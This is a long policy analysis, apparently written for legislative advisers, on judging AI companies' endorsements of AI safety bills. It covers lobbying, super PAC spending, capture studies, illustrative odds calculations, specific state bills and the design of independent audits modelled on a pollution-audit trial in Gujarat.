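Lobbying disclosures don't cover election spending, which can be much larger. Much of it goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports a single national set of AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

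Brockman gave his own money, so his contribution should not count as OpenAI's. It is still relevant, because executives usually own shares in their companies and a personal donation can serve the company's interests. An adviser should record personal and company donations separately and ask the company whether it shares the aims of a group that its president funds.

Birhane and colleagues also name Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as a founder of the super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, but Meta set up its own super PACs with company money. It committed $65 million, then withdrew $25 million in 2026, leaving $40 million. The figure originally announced therefore overstates Meta's contribution by more than 60 percent.

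Anthropic spent company money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about three and a half times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year. The donation counts against the idea that Anthropic wants no serious regulation, but a company trying to raise its rivals' costs might also have made it.

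When Anthropic announced the gift, it said the group opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Eight months later, the company was circulating its draft federal bill, which would have replaced some state rules with weaker ones. It is reasonable to ask Anthropic which position its lobbyists now take in meetings.

The donation also affects which voices an adviser should count as independent. Brad Carson, who criticised the preemption clause in the June federal draft, helped found the organisation behind Public First Action. His argument should be judged on its merits and may well be right, but legislators who hear it from both Anthropic and Carson shouldn't assume the two are unconnected.

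The two sides opposed each other over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Four months before the vote, it had spent more than $1 million against him, while a group funded by Public First Action was spending about $450,000 to support him. Some of the attacks concerned his former job at the data company Palantir rather than his AI bill.

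OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, yet its president, Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against the law's sponsor. Brockman may disagree with his colleagues, or he may accept the law but prefer someone else in Congress. Even so, a legislator considering a similar bill in another state will probably pay more attention to the advertisements than to OpenAI's statement.

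For that reason, the result of a primary is a poor measure of what the money achieved. A targeted candidate can lose for other reasons, and even if the candidate wins, the spending may have persuaded other legislators to avoid regulating AI. Evidence of that effect would have to come from the legislators themselves, or from bills that sponsors dropped or weakened after the campaign began.

### Which questions legislators ask

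Influence can begin before anyone drafts a bill. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held, more often than any other channel of influence. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Other experts feared that companies' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation.

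The state laws bear out part of that prediction. Developers published safety frameworks, and legislators in three states then built their laws around them. This may have been a sensible choice, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation is often beneficial. An adviser can judge whether the companies' example displaced a better option by listing the alternatives available at the time, such as licensing or compulsory tests, and finding out whether the committee considered each one and why it rejected it.

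Hearings offer another way to study the agenda. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing the nation's values against China's. Senators expressed the same ideas, sometimes without the witnesses' qualifications. For instance, Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

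The hearings show that senators and companies shared these ideas, but not that the senators got them from the companies. In some of Leach's examples, a senator used the idea before a company did. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and Nvidia's chief scientist used the same image at the third. Booker may have picked it up from the industry elsewhere, or from ordinary conversation. Leach was also the only person who coded the testimony, so we don't know whether another reader would have found the same themes.

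The shared ideas did not rule out strict proposals either. Altman proposed licensing at the first hearing, and Blumenthal later published a framework with Senator Josh Hawley that included a licensing agency, although Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Believing in AI's benefits evidently doesn't commit anyone to light regulation, since the largest estimate of those benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long argued for strong safety rules.

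### What companies tell regulators and what they withhold

Companies might also influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical studies. Tran and colleagues tested this with the public comments. They started with 13,698 comments, removed short comments, duplicates and supplementary material, and used a language model to extract citations from the rest. They checked the model's accuracy against comments annotated by people.

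Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as company comments of the same length, which counts against the idea that companies swamp regulators with evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. When companies cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

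Tran and colleagues conclude that companies rely more on status and experience than on outside evidence. That goes a little beyond the data, since a company describing how its own security team works may have nothing to cite. Organisations outside industry also rely on their own work. Of the 38 organisations that made more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were companies.

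Counting citations also can't detect information that a company leaves out. In nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts named "information management", which usually meant withholding facts about models or how companies develop them. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. If a company claims that a proposed test would be useless or cause long delays, an adviser can ask for the internal results behind the claim. If the company refuses because the results are confidential, it could still show them to the committee's staff in private.

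Independent experts can fill some of the gap, but companies fund many of them. In ten of the interviews, experts raised industry influence on academia, including research grants, professorships and academics' dependence on companies for computing power. One observed that companies can support people who already agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their views. A witness with industry funding may therefore be sincere, but the views of funded researchers may still reach a committee more often than equally good views that no company supports.

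### Attempts at influence and proof of it

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to catalogue what companies do. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, sponsoring research and retaliating against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits.

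That number depends heavily on which articles the team chose and how it read them. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had shared but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they agreed completely on 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped the cases they could not resolve. The catalogue is a useful list of mechanisms to look for, but the count is a poor estimate of how common they are.

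Several of the mechanisms would not count as capture under the outcome test. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the largest group involved breaking laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them in contentious ways. A company that breaks a copyright law has not necessarily influenced anyone who writes or enforces it.

Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about unclear or inconsistent rules appeared in seven. Recognising such an argument does not establish whether it is true. Companies that complain about conflicting state laws are sometimes right, as they are about the rules on age verification.

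None of these four studies can show that a company changed a law. The interviews record perceptions, the news articles mostly record attempts, the comments show what evidence people submitted, and the hearings show which ideas senators and witnesses shared. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not identify causes, although they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Tran and colleagues note that many of the proposals they studied have not yet led to any regulation, so for those proposals there is no outcome to compare with the comments.

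Even a regulator's direct response to a company is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

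Better evidence connects a dated request to a change in the text, as with Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047. If New York's new AI office uses its power to write rules under the RAISE Act, an adviser could compare the proposed rules with the companies' comments and the final version, and check whether anyone outside the industry had asked for the same changes.

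## Reaching a judgement on an endorsement

After running the five checks, an adviser has to judge both whether the law would be good for the public and what the company's support shows about the company. The two judgements may differ, because a selfish company can back a good law and a sincere company can back one that leaves people less safe.

### Two verdicts from five checks

Each check contributes to both verdicts, but in different ways:

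| Check | For the verdict on the law | For the verdict on the company |
|---|---|---|
| How much the law would change | Which duties are new for developers as a group | What compliance would cost the supporter |
| What the company changed in the text | What the public gained or lost between drafts | Which duties it asked to remove, and whether it offered a substitute |
| Its positions on rival bills | Which alternatives could have passed | Whether it gave up a lighter option |
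| What the law would stop others from doing | Which powers states, courts and officials would lose | Whether it expects a later law to cancel the duties it endorsed |
| Lobbying, money and trade associations | Which options legislators may never have considered | Whether its other conduct matches its public position |

A legislator can use the verdict on the law to decide how to vote, and the verdict on the company to decide later whether to believe its claims, for example when it tells a committee that a proposed test is impossible and nobody outside the company can check.

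It is best to judge the law first, as if nobody had endorsed it, by comparing it with no law and with the best alternative that had a real chance of passing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives this kind of verdict on the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026. He considers it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Anyone who agrees with him should ask Congress to fix the preemption clause, whichever companies support the bill.

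The adviser should judge a light law by what the least careful developer would do under it, not by the character of the company endorsing it. Such a law lets developers set their own safety standards, so it works better when they are conscientious. But it covers every large developer, and the one that endorses it may be the most careful of them.

### Putting odds on a company's commitment

For the second verdict, suppose an adviser wants to judge whether a company is committed, meaning it would accept costly rules for the sake of safety, or opportunistic, meaning it backs only laws whose design favours it. The adviser starts with even odds that the company is committed. For each thing the company does, the adviser estimates how likely each kind of company would be to do it, divides the probability for a committed company by the probability for an opportunistic one, and multiplies the odds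 by the result.

In this example, all the probabilities are invented:

| What the company does | Chance if committed | Chance if opportunistic | Odds multiplied by | New odds of commitment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Backs a law that codifies existing practice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |
| Backs a stricter bill that its rivals oppose | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
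| Circulates a bill with ceiling preemption and a high trigger for halting a model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The first endorsement barely changes the odds, the second changes them a lot, and the third observation reverses most of that change. The order in which they are considered does not affect the result.

Anthropic's record resembles this sequence. The company backed SB 53 and then the Massachusetts evaluations, and later circulated its own federal bill. But 60 percent is not an estimate of Anthropic's commitment, and small changes to the inputs would give a very different answer.

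The example sets the chance that a committed company would circulate such a bill at 0.2, but Anthropic had unusual reasons to distrust federal officials. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A committed company with that experience might well want a judge to approve any order to halt a model. If the adviser raises the 0.2 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the last step multiplies the odds by 5/6 instead of 1/3, and the final odds become 3.75 to 1, a probability of 79 percent. Raising the figure to 0.5 is probably too generous, since the bill would also limit the states.

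Dependence between the observations can mislead in the other direction. Multiplying the numbers in the table assumes that, among companies of the same kind, those that back the strict state bill are as likely as the others to circulate the federal one. But an opportunistic company that already plans to ask Congress to override state laws gives up less by backing a strict state bill. Suppose that 30 percent of such companies would back it, instead of 15 percent. Backing the strict bill then only doubles the odds, and the final odds are 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43 percent.

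An adviser can also count the same evidence several times. If three states copy one strict bill and a company endorses all three versions, multiplying the odds by 4 for each endorsement turns even odds into 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98 percent. But if the company's policy team made one decision and applied it in every state, the three endorsements provide little more evidence than one, which would give a probability of 80 percent.

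The starting odds are also a choice. Someone who starts by thinking that one company in four is committed ends at 33 percent with the numbers in the table. Two advisers who disagree about the result may still agree that the strict bill is the best evidence, and that it is worth finding out what the company expected Congress to do when it backed that bill. It also helps to write down the probabilities before looking up what the company did, since it is easy to adjust them afterwards to suit an existing opinion.

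### Anthropic and SB 53

SB 53 is better for the public than no law. It lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, protects some whistleblowers and gives the state information about models that companies use only internally. It takes little away from anyone else. An analysis by the California Assembly lists a ban on local regulation of frontier models among the late amendments, but the state legislature can still strengthen the law.

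Whether the stricter July draft would have been better depends on its chance of becoming law. Suppose that draft, with its audit requirement and $10 million maximum penalty, was worth 20 units of benefit to the public and the final bill 8. If the final bill was certain to become law, the cuts were worth making only if the July draft had less than a 40 percent chance. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 doesn't show whether it did, because his stated objections did not cover audits or penalties.

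The bill's sponsors (Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) still backed it after the cuts, and so did a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups. Their support is some evidence that people who had wanted a strong bill settled for the final one because they thought they could not get much more that year.

By Anthropic's account, the bill codified its existing practice, so the endorsement is weak evidence of commitment. It is still a little stronger than the example suggests. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* notes that major trade groups were lobbying against it at the time. An opportunistic company could have stayed silent and let them oppose the bill. If 60 percent of committed companies and 40 percent of opportunistic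 ones would have endorsed it, the endorsement multiplies the odds of commitment by 1.5, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent.

On the most charitable reading, Anthropic wanted a stronger law and took the best one available after a veto. Its 2024 warning about relying on transparency alone, the improvements it requested when it endorsed SB 53, and its later support for the stricter bills in Illinois and Massachusetts all fit this reading. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that Anthropic also supported House Bill 4705, which went further than the Illinois audit bill by adding duties to protect children who use chatbots. That support probably cost Anthropic little, because it sells mainly to businesses.

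The most sceptical reading is that Anthropic waited to endorse the bill until it was harmless to the company. On this reading, Anthropic got credit for supporting regulation while its competitors had to match its disclosures, and it helped establish a light law that Congress could later make the national maximum. Its federal draft of October 2026 fits this reading, because it would override state rules on disclosure and audits while giving regulators almost no power to update the federal ones.

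To decide between the two readings, we would need to know what Anthropic told Senator Wiener's office about the audit between 16 July 2025, when a committee added it, and early September, when it was removed. If a dated message shows that Anthropic argued for keeping the audit, the charitable reading is right about the most important provision that the bill lost. If the message shows that Anthropic asked for the deletion, the company helped to weaken the law before praising it. If Anthropic never mentioned the audit, it was probably content to let others do the lobbying. Its support for the Illinois audit eight months later makes the charitable reading more likely, but it may have changed its mind in the meantime.

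### OpenAI and SB 3444

OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield calls for a different verdict on the law. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), made publishing a safety plan a condition of the shield but did not otherwise require it, so a developer that published nothing would have broken no rule and would only have remained open to lawsuits. The only violation the bill named was making a false or misleading statement in a certificate about an agreement with a federal agency, and it set no penalty for that.

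The conditions were somewhat stricter than press accounts suggested, because a developer also had to have followed its plan before releasing the model. A developer that negligently skipped a test would therefore have kept the shield only if its plan had not promised that test. But on a plain reading, the developer did not have to keep following the plan after release, even though the plan had to describe how it would watch for harm. A developer could also skip both the plan and the report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

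An easier route was also open to a developer with a similar plan, which counted as meeting the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's code of practice or made a suitable evaluation agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed the code, so it could probably have used this route at once.

In return, victims of the largest disasters would have lost the right to sue a developer that was merely careless. The shield covered harm from weapons and from crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention, such as a destructive cyberattack. By the time of the April hearings, California already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so Illinois would have gained few documents from them. The bill had no revenue threshold, so it might have persuaded some smaller developers to publish. That benefit is small compared with the loss of compensation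 for 100 or more deaths, and the public would have been better off with no law.

OpenAI's support is harder to interpret, because the company later rejected the bill's main provision. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony from May 2026 in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped to align state rules with emerging national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken this for support.

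On a charitable reading, OpenAI wanted uniform rules, didn't object to a clause that somebody else had written, and corrected the mistake a month later. The bill's two easier routes to compliance closely match what OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to accept in California in 2025, so uniformity was a real aim. The bill would also have lapsed once federal rules covered the same issues, which a company mainly seeking a lasting shield would not have wanted. In the same testimony, OpenAI backed SB 315, apparently the first state bill with third-party audits that it had endorsed.

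But the claim of silence is hard to accept. Without the shield, developers would have had no reason to meet SB 3444's conditions, and the bill would have had almost no content. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, called the measure "an initiative of OpenAI", and Transformer attributes the same phrase to the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham. As the bill's initiator, OpenAI can be expected to have read the shield clause.

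The most sceptical reading is therefore that OpenAI proposed the shield to see whether a state would accept it, then disowned it when the bill caused outrage. Bullock had called the bill a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". Experts already thought it unlikely to pass, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record shows that the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, so OpenAI gave up very little by disowning the shield. Suppose that, after such an outcry, 90 percent of companies that had never wanted the shield would disown it, as would 60 percent of those that had. The disavowal then multiplies the odds that OpenAI never wanted the shield by only 1.5.

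The judgement depends on who wrote the clause that creates the shield. Cunningham's office or OpenAI's lobbyists may still have the first draft that the company sent. If that draft contains the shield, Niedermeyer's account is seriously misleading. If the senator or another group added the clause later, OpenAI's explanation becomes much more believable, although the company would still have testified for a bill that took away victims' rights without mentioning those rights in its testimony.

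Neither answer would establish OpenAI's attitude to regulation in general. Its support for SB 315 was a real change, which Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project welcomed as very positive. But by then negotiators had dropped the child protection duties Senator Mary Edly-Allen had proposed in an earlier version. She told Moore she had switched bills because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the negotiations. An adviser would want to know which red lines were OpenAI's.

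### Common errors

A company's profit from a rule it backs is a good reason to check the rule's design, but not to reject the rule if the design is sound. Suppose a duty to undergo outside evaluation is worth 50 to the public and 5 to a company that already has good test results. A legislator who votes against it to punish the company would be trying to deny the company 5 at the expense of 50 to everyone else. The useful checks are whether the evaluators would use a test that only this company can pass, and whether the duty exempts the models the company sells most.

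The opposite error is to treat any endorsement as proof of sincerity. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, expressed support for SB 315 only after the bill had passed. A group that liked the audits might have done this, but so might a group that disliked them and wanted to be on the winning side. If both were equally likely to do it, the endorsement should not change our estimate of whether the group was sincere.

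The same episode shows why an adviser should not assume that everyone at a company wants the same thing. OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Its president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC from which the company had publicly distanced itself in May. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". One OpenAI researcher hoped that the late endorsement was a sign that the super PAC's behaviour was improving. These people may want different laws, so an adviser should record who said what and find out who has the authority to commit the company. An official position is still the company's, even if half the staff disagree with it.

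Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar distinction when he criticized Anthropic's federal draft. He wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company's policy team seemed to have put business interests ahead of safety, and he hoped other employees would ask questions about this. His appeal makes sense only if those employees might disagree with the policy team and be able to influence it.

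People also go wrong by ignoring what could have passed. Bullock gave Anthropic some credit for its draft bill because no other frontier lab had proposed a comparable one. But he criticised the draft because political momentum had moved towards safety since July and he thought new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act. He was comparing it with what other companies had offered and what Congress might now accept. Mowshowitz also compared it with having no law at any level of government, and doubted that it would make people safer even by that comparison. They would argue more usefully if each first said which comparison he was making.

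The laws that can pass also change over time. According to Transformer, industry opposition led New York to drop an audit requirement from its RAISE Act, and California deleted one from SB 53 in September 2025. In May 2026, the Illinois House passed SB 315, which includes an audit requirement, with no votes against. A company that called a light law the best available in 2025 may have been right, but it would need new evidence to say the same a year later.

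The last error is to judge a company's motives when only the effects of its proposal are observable. Mowshowitz thought the October draft "reads as intentional" and concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. He may be right, but a sincere company that distrusted federal officials could have written the same shutdown clause. A legislator can object to the clause's effect or amend the clause without deciding what Anthropic feared.

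## Using company expertise without giving up control of the text

A legislature can take a company's advice without first working out what the company wants. It can have the company's engineers supply facts while public officials decide what the law will say. Each way of doing this has drawbacks, and some give officials powers that they could use against a company they dislike.

If Carpenter and Moss are right that most regulation is only weakly captured, repairing it makes more sense than abolishing it. Wei and colleagues offer a preliminary list of repairs, based partly on the volume Carpenter and Moss edited.

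### Publishing what companies ask for

Outsiders still don't know who asked California's legislators to delete the audit requirement from SB 53. A committee could prevent this by publishing every draft and amendment a company sends it, and by recording who requested each change the sponsor accepts. The record might show, for example, that a company asked on 28 August to remove the audit, saying there were too few auditors, and that the sponsor agreed five days later. Readers could then check the company's reason against the bill, which already delayed the audit until 2030.

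The record should begin before anyone drafts a bill. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that this stage may be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like.

Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. Companies could make requests by telephone or through a trade association, so the rule would have to cover conversations and rely on staff to record them. Publication could also make engineers less frank, since someone who would privately explain how a thief might steal a model won't do so in a public file. The committee can keep such details confidential and still publish the change the company wants.

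### People who can check a company's claims

If a developer says that a safety test takes six weeks, a committee without technical staff has to accept that estimate or guess. Wei and colleagues therefore consider it urgent to build expertise in government, for example by fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

Companies already pay for some of the expertise that governments use. One expert said that some government roles have no public funding or require outside money, and that companies can fund them. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because technical staff recognise unworkable ideas, or because they share the industry's outlook. Paying them from public funds would remove one reason to suspect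 that they share it.

Governments would have to compete with the salaries at AI companies, which also hire officials away. A two-year ban on joining a developer would make officials less tempted to please a future employer, but it would also put off some good applicants. Wei and colleagues accept that governments have to balance these effects. They suggest better pay and working conditions, and more AI training for the ethics offices that review officials' next jobs.

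They also recommend independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors, so that a researcher who criticises a developer doesn't risk losing grants or computing power. But a government could use public money to reward researchers who agree with it. Long-term grants awarded by an independent panel would reduce that risk.

Consumers and civil society groups need help to take part too. In the Carpenter and Moss volume, Daniel Schwarcz studied programmes that give consumers a voice before insurance regulators. Wei and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, but they warn that wider consultation can slow policy down in a field that changes quickly.

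### Rules that can tighten and officials who could abuse them

A regulator with rulemaking power can keep a law's standards up to date, but companies can influence the regulator too, and it might use the power to weaken the rules. The legislature could let the regulator raise the minimum standard but not lower it. But a badly chosen test would then stay in force until legislators found time to remove it.

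An official who disliked one company could write a rule that only that company would fail, or inspect it every month and leave its rivals alone. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. The law can limit this abuse by requiring that rules cover every developer above a threshold, that the regulator publish a draft with its reasons and take comments, and that inspections follow a fixed schedule. These steps also delay honest officials. If the procedure takes six months, a regulator who discovers a danger in January can't have a rule in place until July. An emergency rule that lapses after 90 days would cover part of that gap.

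Wei and colleagues also mention independent review of proposed rules. In the Carpenter and Moss volume, Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz examine such review, focusing on the White House office that checks federal regulations. That office might catch a rule an agency had written to suit an industry, but it would do little to protect a company if the White House itself were hostile.

Floor preemption, despite the lawsuits it invites over which rule is stricter, lets states act when federal officials neglect their powers.

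Review dates address a different problem, which is that legislators pass a law and move on. If the whole law lapses unless legislators renew it, its opponents can end it by blocking a vote, without having to repeal it. It is safer to keep the duties in force and let the concessions to industry, such as a ceiling on state laws, expire. Companies would then have a reason to come back and bargain, though they would also lobby hard before every deadline.

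### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Most of these safeguards rest on reasoning about incentives, but researchers have tested auditor independence in a large randomised trial. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

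From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The state certified auditors, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

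The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning.
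- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. These showed that 29 percent of the old system's audit readings falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did.

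Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Such firms reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 percent cut. The size of this effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

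Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

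*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a second report by the same researchers, also gives early results from a test of extra government inspections. Plants in the test received about three inspections a year instead of one or two. The regulator sent them more warnings but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and their pollution did not fall significantly.

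### From textile mills to AI developers

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak without the others. As an invented example, suppose an auditor expects to earn $2 million a year from a developer for five more years, and an honest but harsh report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the client. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $5 million. If spot checks have a 20 percent chance of exposing a lenient report, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million, leniency has an expected cost of only $2 million, so the auditor still does better by being lenient. If the state assigns auditors at random, an honest report no longer costs the auditor a client, and the same spot checks are enough to make honesty the better choice.

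Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. One difference between AI and textiles is that competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, while teams measuring pollution from the same chimney should get similar numbers. Spot checks therefore suit factual questions better, such as whether the developer ran a promised test on the version it released.

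There are also far fewer large AI developers than textile plants, and an auditor needs time to learn how each one works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. But longer assignments give auditors more time to absorb the developer's outlook, which random assignment wouldn't prevent. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed noted that AI auditors already attend some of the same events as the companies.

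A large accounting firm might protect its reputation better than Gujarat's small audit firms did. The researchers thought false reporting might be less severe at the state's largest plants, where large, mostly non-profit institutions did the audits, but had no data on them. They also note that even a market with a few large auditors needs oversight to keep reports reliable, judging by recent American experience.

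Weak penalties may limit what honest audits can achieve. A plant in Gujarat could lose its electricity for breaking the rules, whereas a large developer that breaks a state AI law risks a fine equal to minutes of its revenue. The public might learn more about AI developers from better audits, but the developers might not change their conduct much unless customers or regulators react to the reports.

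American AI laws and bills, including the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, still let the audited company choose its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. Even the Illinois act lets a developer replace a strict auditor the following year, though Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The FRONTIER Act's revocable licences may not solve this, because the threat of losing a licence is weak unless somebody rechecks the auditors' work. Gujarat could already withdraw auditors' certification before the trial, and false reports were common.

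California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The June 2026 version in CalMatters' bill database bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it and from auditing a company in which they have an interest. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but auditors can still hope for repeat business from the companies they audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. A state that already pays for a registry could also use it to assign auditors to companies.

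Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay the auditors.

### Rewriting an audit clause

Suppose a bill contains this clause, a simplified version of the Illinois duty: "Each year, a large frontier developer shall retain an independent third party to audit its compliance with this Act." The clause doesn't define "independent", and it lets the developer choose the auditor, set the fee and decide how to handle the report. A committee could replace the clause one sentence at a time.

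1. **Choosing the auditor.** "The Office shall assign each developer an auditor by lottery, for three years, from its register of qualified auditors without a conflict of interest." The auditor can no longer win the contract by being lenient. But the developer may draw an auditor who starts out knowing little about its systems, and the state has to screen candidates for skill and security. A developer that can prove a security risk should get a second draw.

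2. **Paying the auditor.** "The developer shall pay a fee that the Office sets before the lottery, and the Office shall pay the auditor." The fee has to cover the real cost of the work, unlike the old price in Gujarat. Officials may misjudge that cost, so they should publish their estimate and revise it each year.

3. **Deciding what to audit.** "The auditor shall report whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework meets the Office's published criteria." The second half stops a developer from passing with a weak plan, as it could in Illinois. CCIA's Matt Schruers told the panel that Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and he suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He is right that auditors need criteria, but experts warned Wei and colleagues that industry is better placed than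 others to influence such bodies. The Office could start from their standards and keep the power to go further.

4. **Checking the auditor.** "A second assessor shall repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests without notice, and the Office shall remove from the register any auditor who falsified results." If an audit includes 40 tests and the auditor faked five of them, repeating eight at random has a 69 percent chance of catching at least one. The cost is that a second team gets access to the developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the people who do the rechecking might begin to collude with auditors over time, so the Office should rotate them.

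5. **Delivering the report.** "The auditor shall send the full report to the Office and the developer on the same day." The developer then can't press for changes before officials see the findings. The state will hold sensitive documents, however, and has to pay for protecting them.

6. **Acting on the findings.** "A developer that does not correct a failure within 60 days shall pay a penalty for each further day." The extra inspections in Gujarat produced warnings without significantly reducing pollution, so the clause should make a penalty follow automatically. Some failures will take longer than 60 days to fix, and a court should be able to extend the deadline.

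7. **Preventing misuse.** "The Office may not order an additional audit or replace an auditor without a court's approval." This stops a hostile official from harassing one developer, at the price of some delay when an auditor turns out to be incompetent. Software should run the lottery. Gujarat has used software to assign auditors since 2015, and J-PAL notes that neither the auditors nor the regulators can influence who audits a particular company.

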